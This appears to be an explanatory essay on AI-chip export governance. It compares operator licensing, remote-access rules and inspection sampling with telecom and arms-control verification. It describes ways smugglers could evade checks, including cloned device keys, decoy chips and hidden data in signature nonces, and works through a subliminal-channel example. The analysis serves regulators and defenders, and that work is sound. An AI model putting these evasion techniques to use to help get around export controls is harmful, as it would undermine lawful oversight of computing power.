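Before the act was introduced, Representative Foster planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The act covers only tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, which would require operating licences for advanced processors and make each processor check its licence before connecting.

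Supporters of licensing can reply that the mechanism need not be secret. The manufacturer can publish the design, and a block that only checks signatures gives the authority no access to a customer's data. Petrie proposes that auditors inspect the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes.

A compromised chip could still hide data in its nonces, since encrypted data looks random. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per round and acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated data centres. At two rounds a day, each chip could leak about 7 megabytes a year, more than enough for a customer's encryption keys.

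Publishing the design also doesn't limit the authority's power to refuse a licence. A government could use that power against an ally in a trade dispute, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators too much control could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. Sharing the signing power would help. Network failures are easier to deal with. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

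Petrie, and O'Gara and colleagues, think licensing could appeal to industry if it gave buyers access to chips they could not otherwise import. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, selling licences that unlock extra features on Intel's processors. However, a customer without an Intel licence loses only those features, while an accelerator without an operating licence may not work at all.

The industry also calls chip security measures untested. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that working prototypes already run on H100s. Those prototypes verify location, and neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype of a licensing system, so the objection is stronger against Foster's planned bill than against the Chip Security Act.

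### Who is asking for the licence?

A chip can verify the authority's signature on a licence, but the authority cannot identify a chip from its nonce. The main version of Petrie's security block has no device key, so the authority cannot distinguish a smuggled chip's random nonce from an approved chip's. An operator with approval for 1,000 chips could leave 200 of them switched off and submit nonces from 200 smuggled ones. To prevent this, the authority could require each chip to sign its nonces with a device key, but the scheme would then depend on owners being unable to extract that key.

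Licences in the firmware design name a device, but a registered chip keeps its ID when someone moves it to another country. It will keep running as long as the registered operator keeps applying for its licences. If each chip needs a new licence every week, hiding 1,000 diverted chips would take 52,000 false requests a year. Each request could be evidence against the company that signed it, so the authority needs to know which company signed it.

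#### Tying an operator to its chips

An authority could enrol operators as follows.

1. It establishes who the company is from its registration documents and ownership records.
2. The company generates a key pair and signs a nonce from the authority to show that it holds the private key. This key becomes its operator credential.
3. Each of the company's chips signs another nonce with its device key.
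4. The authority compares the chips' IDs with the manufacturer's sales records. Without this step, a company could rent somebody else's GPUs for an hour and enrol them as its own.
5. The authority stores the list of chips under the company's name and accepts licence requests for them only if the operator credential signed the request.
6. When the company sells a chip, both buyer and seller sign the transfer, and the authority moves the chip to the buyer's list.

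With such a list, a thief who stole a server would also need the owner's credential to obtain licences for it. The authority would also notice if two companies claimed the same chip.

A valid request still proves only that someone with access to the credential took part. An employee might have copied the key, several related companies might share it, or an approved company might lend its credential to an unapproved one for a fee. In each case, the authority would receive the same signature and its records would still list the approved company.

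Keeping the credential in a smart card or hardware security module solves part of this problem, because the device can sign requests without releasing the key. Petrie recommends such modules for the authority's keys, and operators could use them too. A thief would have to take the device or break into a computer connected to it, and would lose access once the owner recovered or disconnected it. An operator would also find it harder to blame a suspicious request on a copied key.

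An operator can lend its card to someone else, or keep the card and sign whatever the borrower sends, and hardware does not prevent either. Requiring approval from two employees protects a company against one dishonest employee, but not the authority against a dishonest company. Deterring lending is mainly a matter for the law. If the registered operator is liable for every chip on its list, it takes a serious risk by signing for somebody else.

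The proposals for licensing chips cover operators in much less detail than hardware. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that owners could apply by email or through a web portal, and his 2025 paper leaves authorisation decisions out of scope. O'Gara and colleagues describe issuing licences as primarily a policy question. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes chip registries, chain-of-custody records and customer checks in its plan for a global pause on large training runs. These would all help with enrolment, but neither of Petrie's papers specifies how an operator should prove its identity, replace a lost credential or transfer its registration when another company buys it. Banks and the companies that issue website certificates already have procedures for similar problems, which a regulator could build on.

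### Why the remote-access rule needs customer records

Even a perfectly authenticated operator may be renting its chips to someone else. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet demand from Chinese companies that had turned to renting chips abroad.

BIS, the export-control agency, responded with its November 2026 rule. It requires an export licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. The threshold is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

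A Malaysian data centre could have 10,000 H100s, all genuine, correctly located and enrolled to the right operator. Three local resellers could then rent 300 chips each on behalf of the same Chinese group. The group would have access to 900 chips, which is over the threshold, but every check on the chips and the operator would give the same result as before. Detecting the problem would require information about the resellers' customers.

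The rule covers arrangements like this. It applies to access through intermediaries and counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight says the rule can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains advanced models for a Chinese company.

Exporters must therefore obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. The National Law Review article describes this more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

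BIS had already imposed a similar duty on some sales to China. Under a January 2026 policy, importers in China and Macau must vet their customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

Customer records also have to stay up to date, because an enrolment check on the day of delivery would miss any later change. Chips delivered lawfully can need new authorisation if the data centre later starts renting them to a restricted company. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

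The rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the company files a report. Neither a device key nor an operator credential can show that a customer qualifies, because the exemption depends on what the customer is computing.

The rule's legal basis is less settled than its wording suggests. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "remote access" and departs from earlier guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed explicit authority over such services.

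Cryptography could make the customer records more reliable. Each customer could sign its rental requests with its own credential, and the data centre could record which chips it used and for how long. An auditor could then add up each customer's use, and the data centre could not invent a signed request afterwards. But a reseller could sign every request in its own name without revealing who was paying it.

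## How does the threat model of compute governance differ from that of telecom?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they stand to gain. Much of the evidence about broken challenge-response schemes comes from telecom, so its value for compute governance depends on how similar the two threat models are. Phone companies mostly worry that a stranger will copy a subscriber's key, which makes the subscriber the victim. In compute governance, the rightful holder of a credential may be the one misusing it, as when a reseller hides its customers.

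The table takes the regulator's worst case, where the accelerator's owner is the one cheating.

| | Phone network | Regulator checking accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Main attackers | Fraudsters and eavesdroppers | The owner, possibly with a state's help |
| Does the holder want the key protected? | Usually, since a thief can run up the bill | Not if a copy would hide a diverted chip |
| Attacker's time alone with the device | Often minutes | Years |
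| Gain from one key | One subscriber's account and calls | Cover for one diverted chip |
| Does the device need a live connection? | Yes, to make calls | No, unless the chip enforces a licence |
| How a clone shows up | Two copies register, or strange calls appear on the bill | Possibly never, if only the clone answers |
| Replacing a compromised key | Send a new SIM | Impossible for an Nvidia GPU's identity key |
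| Cost of failure | Lost revenue and privacy | Computing power in the wrong hands |

### Who wants the key protected?

GSM's designers mainly worried about outsiders. ETSI's *Digital cellular telecommunications system; Security aspects* (1997), a European standard, names two threats: impersonating subscribers with manipulated phones and eavesdropping on the radio signal. Brookson's *GSM Security* explains that the aim was to make GSM as secure as the fixed telephone network, and that the radio link was the weakest part.

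GSM's designers did not fully trust subscribers either. Olawski's *Security in the GSM network* says they wanted customers to be able to change phones easily without ever learning their own authentication keys, which the SIM card made possible. Welte's *GSM Security Problems* tells operators that "the subscriber is a potential attacker" and lists SIM cloning as a risk.

Some people did use copied SIMs. The attack on COMP128 originally required the card and its PIN, so the subscriber was best placed to carry it out. But subscribers gained little from copying their own SIMs, because they paid for the calls made with either card. A copy was useful as a spare, or perhaps for sharing a flat-rate contract.

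An accelerator's owner has more to gain from copying a device key than a telecom subscriber does, because the owner can use the copy to answer inspectors while the real chip runs in another country. The owner's likely capabilities depend on the rule being enforced. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers a treaty between rival powers and assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. That assumption is sensible for a treaty but far too pessimistic for most smuggling cases.

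Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes three levels of attacker. Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting duties would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States could open chips and edit their circuits, or plant a backdoor during design or manufacture.

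Ansari doubts that the small circuits in Petrie's off-switch design leave enough room for protection against the second group. Disturbing the voltage is a reasonable concern, since a well-timed fault might make a circuit accept an invalid licence. Measuring power use is less of a threat to the main version of the design, because its circuits check signatures with a public key and contain no secret to extract.

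Many chip operators are honest, and the telecom threat model suits them quite well. A cloud company that rents GPUs to banks wants its device keys kept secret because its customers rely on attestation. It worries about hackers, thieves and bribed employees, as a phone company does. But a regulator cannot tell from a valid signature whether the operator is honest, so it has to design the check for dishonest operators.

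The threat model for compute governance also has to allow for attacks becoming cheaper. According to Olawski, GSM phones do not authenticate the network because the designers thought a fake base station would be too expensive to be worth building. In 2008 a team built a working base station using about $4,500 of radio and power equipment. Accelerators may not stay in service as long as GSM has, but the cost of attacking Intel's attestation fell from an estimated $170,000 to under $1,000.

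### The power to refuse service

A phone company can stop a cheat without finding them, because a SIM has little value without a network that accepts it. Under ETSI's standard, the network must deny access if authentication fails and the network is not at fault.

An accelerator needs only electricity, cooling and data to be useful. A diverted GPU can keep training models even if it fails a check or never answers one. Nvidia could refuse to repair the GPU or to sell its owner more chips, but neither would stop it from computing. A regulator therefore has to find the GPU and then persuade a court or another government to act, which may be impossible if the GPU is already in China.

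Enforcing licences on the chip would bring compute governance closer to telecom, because the owner would regularly need new ones from the authority. But the licence check would run on hardware the owner holds, and an owner who disabled it would still have a working accelerator. In telecom, a subscriber who alters a phone to skip authentication still can't make calls, because the operator controls access from its own equipment.

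The two systems also differ in what they can safely allow during a failure. When a network fault prevents authentication, the GSM standard lets a phone that has already registered continue making calls, but does not let a new phone register. A regulator could similarly let GPUs that recently passed a check keep their status for a few days, while new ones wait. But a phone company can usually tell whether its own network has failed, whereas a GPU's owner could fake the fault. The grace period would therefore have to be short and followed by a new check.

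### Two copies of one key

A cloned SIM can be detected because the network has to decide where to send incoming calls. If two copies of a SIM register in different areas, the network treats them as one phone that has moved, and only the latest registration is valid, according to *Some considerations about IMSI Detach DoS Attack* (Munaut, 2011), a post to a developers' mailing list.

Using a cloned SIM alongside the original does not necessarily raise an alarm. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion of the attack on COMP128, David Wagner relayed reports that an incoming call would ring one of the two phones at random, and that some American networks had no system for detecting fraud. Marc Briceno had heard that networks in Europe, the United States and Asia did not check for duplicates, although operators and equipment makers had often claimed that they did.

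Kaspersky (2016) describes a later improvement by operators, a check that alerts them when a subscriber suddenly registers far from the previous location. A clone that stays near the original can avoid triggering this check.

Such a check could work better for GPUs than for phones, because people carry phones around and GPUs in a data centre rarely move. If a GPU answered in Kuala Lumpur at noon and in Shanghai an hour later, it would have had to travel at 3,750 km/h. Even a move across town should match a transfer or repair that the owner has reported. The regulator could therefore investigate every unexplained change of location, which would be impractical for a phone company.

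The check depends on both copies answering. In phone fraud, the victim keeps using the genuine SIM, unaware of the clone, and may notice missed calls or complain about the bill. A smuggler who clones a device key controls both copies, so nobody has a reason to complain. The smuggler can also keep the diverted GPU offline, so the regulator sees only one GPU, which never moves.

Clone detection is therefore most useful to a regulator against thieves. If someone copied a key from an honest cloud company's GPU and used it elsewhere, the company's GPU would keep answering challenges and the two copies would conflict. Against the owner, clone detection would mainly catch mistakes, such as reconnecting the diverted GPU to the internet before disabling its attestation software.

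### What a failure costs

Phone companies can absorb some losses from fraud. Wagner put fraud on North America's older analogue networks at more than $500 million a year, and the industry survived. Operators can also usually replace compromised keys. SK Telecom's breach was expensive, but new SIMs made the stolen keys useless.

A regulator can also tolerate small losses, as long as the missing chips stay spread among many buyers. If smugglers diverted 1% of a million accelerators to hundreds of small companies, the 10,000 missing chips would weaken the export rules but would probably not change who can train the most advanced models. A single buyer with all 10,000 would have as many as the secret project in Petrie's threat model was trying to unlock. Recovering the chips later would not undo the training, since the buyer could have already copied the model elsewhere.

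The share of missing chips is therefore an incomplete measure of failure. A regulator would also need to know whether the missing chips went to the same place, but challenge-response provides no information about chips that do not respond.

### Pay-TV cards

Pay television is a closer comparison than telecom in one respect, because the people attacking the smart cards were often the customers who held them. A satellite broadcaster sends the same encrypted signal to everyone, and the card in a subscriber's receiver provides the keys to decrypt it. Viewers who wanted free channels could spend as long as they liked attacking the cards at home. Receivers often had no way to send anything back to the broadcaster, so copied cards could work without the broadcaster noticing.

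Attack tools also spread from one industry to another. According to the Black Hat presentation on copied SIMs, a family of microcontrollers became popular for hacking satellite television and was soon used in a SIM emulator. Compute regulators should expect the same. TEE.fail demonstrated its attack on blockchain networks, but the attack is also relevant to any export rule that relies on the same processors.

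A pay-TV broadcaster can encrypt next month's programmes with new keys, so a pirate with last month's keys has to start again. A GPU's owner, by contrast, already has everything needed to train a model. Operating licences would give a regulator something like the broadcaster's control, because each licence would expire and the owner would need another.

Pay-TV piracy was also easier to spread because every card had to decrypt the same broadcast, so one extracted key could serve thousands of viewers. An AI chip's device key covers only that chip, so the licence-signing key is the closer parallel.

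### Counting missiles without locating them

Another problem export control shares with arms control is that the party under inspection may distrust the inspector. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a system to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

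In the scheme ScienceBlogs (2018) describes, trucks would have moved missiles and dummies between the silos so that nobody outside the American military knew where the missiles were. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets queried the units, each would reply "missile" or "no missile" with an authentication code. More than 100 "missile" replies would show that the United States had broken the agreement.

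Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the authentication codes could carry hidden messages. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, since 2^10 = 1,024. If the Soviets could hide that much in a reply, they might learn where the missiles were and target them in a first strike.

Parts of the history are uncertain, but the mathematics does not depend on it. ScienceBlogs relies mainly on Simmons's recollections and reports a reader's doubts that the arms treaty in question limited Minuteman missiles. It also says that the National Security Agency thought the hidden messages would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the project was dropped because of its cost.

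#### How a signature can hide a message

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, starts with an example of hiding one bit in a message. Every message has two valid encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text. The inspected party decrypts whichever version the device produces, sees only the agreed message and lets it through. The inspector can tell the versions apart and reads one as 0 and the other as 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

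Digital signatures can hide much more. Simmons used a scheme by ElGamal whose equation has the same form as the one for ECDSA:

s × k = m + r × d (mod n)

Normally k is random. But the signer can use a secret message as k, and the signature will still be valid. Anyone who knows the private key d can then recover the message:

k = (m + r × d) / s (mod n)

In the earlier toy example, n = 23, d = 7 and the signature on m = 4 is r = 3, s = 5. A reader who knows d can recover the hidden message by calculating (4 + 7 × 3) / 5 = 5. The signature looks like any other to everyone else. Simmons argued that detecting the channel would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

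An attestation signed with 256-bit ECDSA could carry almost 256 hidden bits. If 100,000 GPUs each attested once a day, they could leak about 3.2 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take more than 850 years, but a 128-bit encryption key would fit in one signature.

Nobody has reported such a channel in Nvidia's GPUs. Somebody would need a copy of the device key to read one that used k in this way, and Nvidia says it destroys all copies of the identity key during manufacturing. But a signer can also hide a few bits without sharing the key, by trying different values of k until the last eight bits of the signature match the bits it wants to hide. This takes 256 attempts on average.

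Data leaks through signed answers are a minor worry for a data centre connected to the internet, because a malicious chip would have easier ways to send data out. They matter more for an isolated military or government facility, where the signed answers might be the only data that leaves. The random numbers that Petrie's off-switch blocks send out raise the same problem.

### What the inspected party needs

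*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes the problem of treaty verification as getting two "mutually distrusting (and presumed deceitful)" parties to trust the same equipment. The host, who owns the site, wants to know that the equipment reports only what the treaty allows. The monitor wants to know that the host has not altered the reports.

The host therefore needs to read each message before it leaves. Simmons explains that if the monitor and host share a secret key, a host who has the key in advance can forge reports, so the monitor has to withhold it until after the transmission. Until then, the host has to trust that the message contains nothing beyond the report. Public-key cryptography removes this problem, since the host can check a message before forwarding it but cannot create a false one. GPU attestation already has this advantage,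 because the report passes through the owner's server.

The host also needs to know that the chip cannot hide data in the signature. A chip can calculate the nonce k from the message and its private key, but the host cannot confirm this without the private key. A better solution is a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, so the chip cannot encode data in its choice of signature.

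The host is also safer from false accusations if only the device can sign, because a monitor that shared the device's secret key could forge a report of a violation.

These needs limit how much a verifier can ask to see. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness a state needs to show that it complies is believed to make it less secure. They treat it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Export checks on identity and location require relatively little disclosure, but a treaty on what states may train would require evidence about what the chips are running.

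Cankaya proposes a system for such a treaty in which confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form. Devices on the network cables record the traffic and send the verifier only signed digests, which commit the prover to the data without revealing it. The verifier later picks records at random, and the prover enters them into a secure evaluation system that discloses only an agreed result.

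The prover also receives everything the verifier's devices send out, and recalculates the digests to check for hidden data. This works because each digest has only one correct value. The prover could not check a randomised signature attached to the digest in this way, so the choice of signature scheme would matter too. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes.

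### Do attacks have to work in bulk?

Some proponents argue that hardware checks need not withstand every attack. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators running for weeks, so a method that unlocks only a few chips would not help an attacker much. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. On this view, the checks are adequate if evading the rules costs ordinary smugglers more than obeying them, and if a state's attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

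The argument is convincing for on-chip licences. An owner who wants to use 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the check on every one, and each must then run reliably in a cluster. Damaging half of them in the process would be very expensive.

This argument is less convincing for location checks. One extracted key lets a decoy answer for one diverted chip, so a smuggler profits whenever extracting the key costs less than the profit on the chip. If a GPU sells for $10,000 more in China than it cost, a smuggling ring could make money by hiding 50 of them with keys that cost $5,000 each to extract. A buyer who wants a cluster of thousands can collect the chips from many rings, so no single ring has to work on a large scale.

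The cost per key may also fall as an attacker handles more chips, for example if an attack costs $1 million to develop and another $200 per chip to use.

| Chips attacked | Cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 10 | $100,200 |
| 1,000 | $1,200 |
| 10,000 | $300 |

At these figures, the attack is too expensive for a small smuggler but not for a large one. The argument that attacks do not scale holds if each chip needs days on an expensive machine, but not if the attacker can develop the method once and then hand it to technicians. TEE.fail appears to be a method that technicians could repeat. At 15 minutes per processor, 10,000 processors would take 2,500 hours, or about three months for five people. No one has published a comparable attack on an Nvidia GPU's device key, so the cost per GPU is unknown.

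Other attacks don't have to be repeated on each chip. Ansari considers a backdoor planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, because it would affect a whole production run. Someone who stole a licence-signing key could also forge licences for every chip that accepts its signatures.

Regulators should therefore ask anyone who tests an accelerator's security to estimate both the cost of the first successful attack and the cost of the next thousand. Most published descriptions of attacks include only the cost of the first.

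### Checking 300 chips at random

Diversion on a large scale has a disadvantage for smugglers, since it leaves a lot of chips missing from their registered locations. An inspector can find such a gap without checking most of the register. If 1% of the chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with a probability of 99%. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is

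1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result is about the same for a register of 100,000 chips as for one of a million, because it depends on the share of chips that is missing.

The 300 chips have to be in different servers. An inspector might be tempted to save time by testing all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers, which makes 304. But smugglers usually divert whole servers, so the other seven GPUs in a server add almost no information. The chance of finding a gap would then be only

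1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 32%

At ten minutes per server, visiting 300 servers would take 50 hours plus travel. The travel could take longer than the visits if the servers are spread over several countries.

The inspector's choice of servers must be unpredictable, like a nonce, or the owner could move genuine GPUs into the chosen servers beforehand. The inspector must also give short notice, so that the owner can't fill a gap before the inspector arrives.

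Counting boxes is not enough, as the dummy servers in New York showed. The inspector should send each GPU a challenge over a direct connection. The inspector could also give it a calculation that only an accelerator could finish in time, to rule out the possibility that the case contains a small computer with a cloned key.

A missing chip does not prove diversion. If smugglers had diverted 1% of the chips and another 2% were away for repair, a sample of 300 would include about three diverted chips and six under repair. Cankaya warns that inspections deter less if a cheat can blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, while treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy an agreement. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate a discrepancy. For example, the owner of a missing GPU might have a week to produce it or a repair company's records.

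Finding one diverted chip can be enough to deter a smuggler who needs to stay hidden. Cankaya applies a model by Aumann and Lindell in which cheating does not pay if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Deterring a smuggler who expected to gain $10 million would require a penalty of at least $10.5 million if the chance of detection were 95%. Checking only 38 servers would lower that chance to 32%, and the penalty would then have to exceed $31 million. Fines can be that large, but a shell company with no assets may never pay them, so prison sentences and the loss of future supplies may matter more.

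Smaller diversions are much harder to find. If only 0.1% of the chips were missing, 300 checks would find a missing chip about 26% of the time, and the inspector would need almost 3,000 checks to reach 95%. Four separate rounds of 300 checks in a year would raise the chance to 70%, as long as the chips stayed missing between visits.
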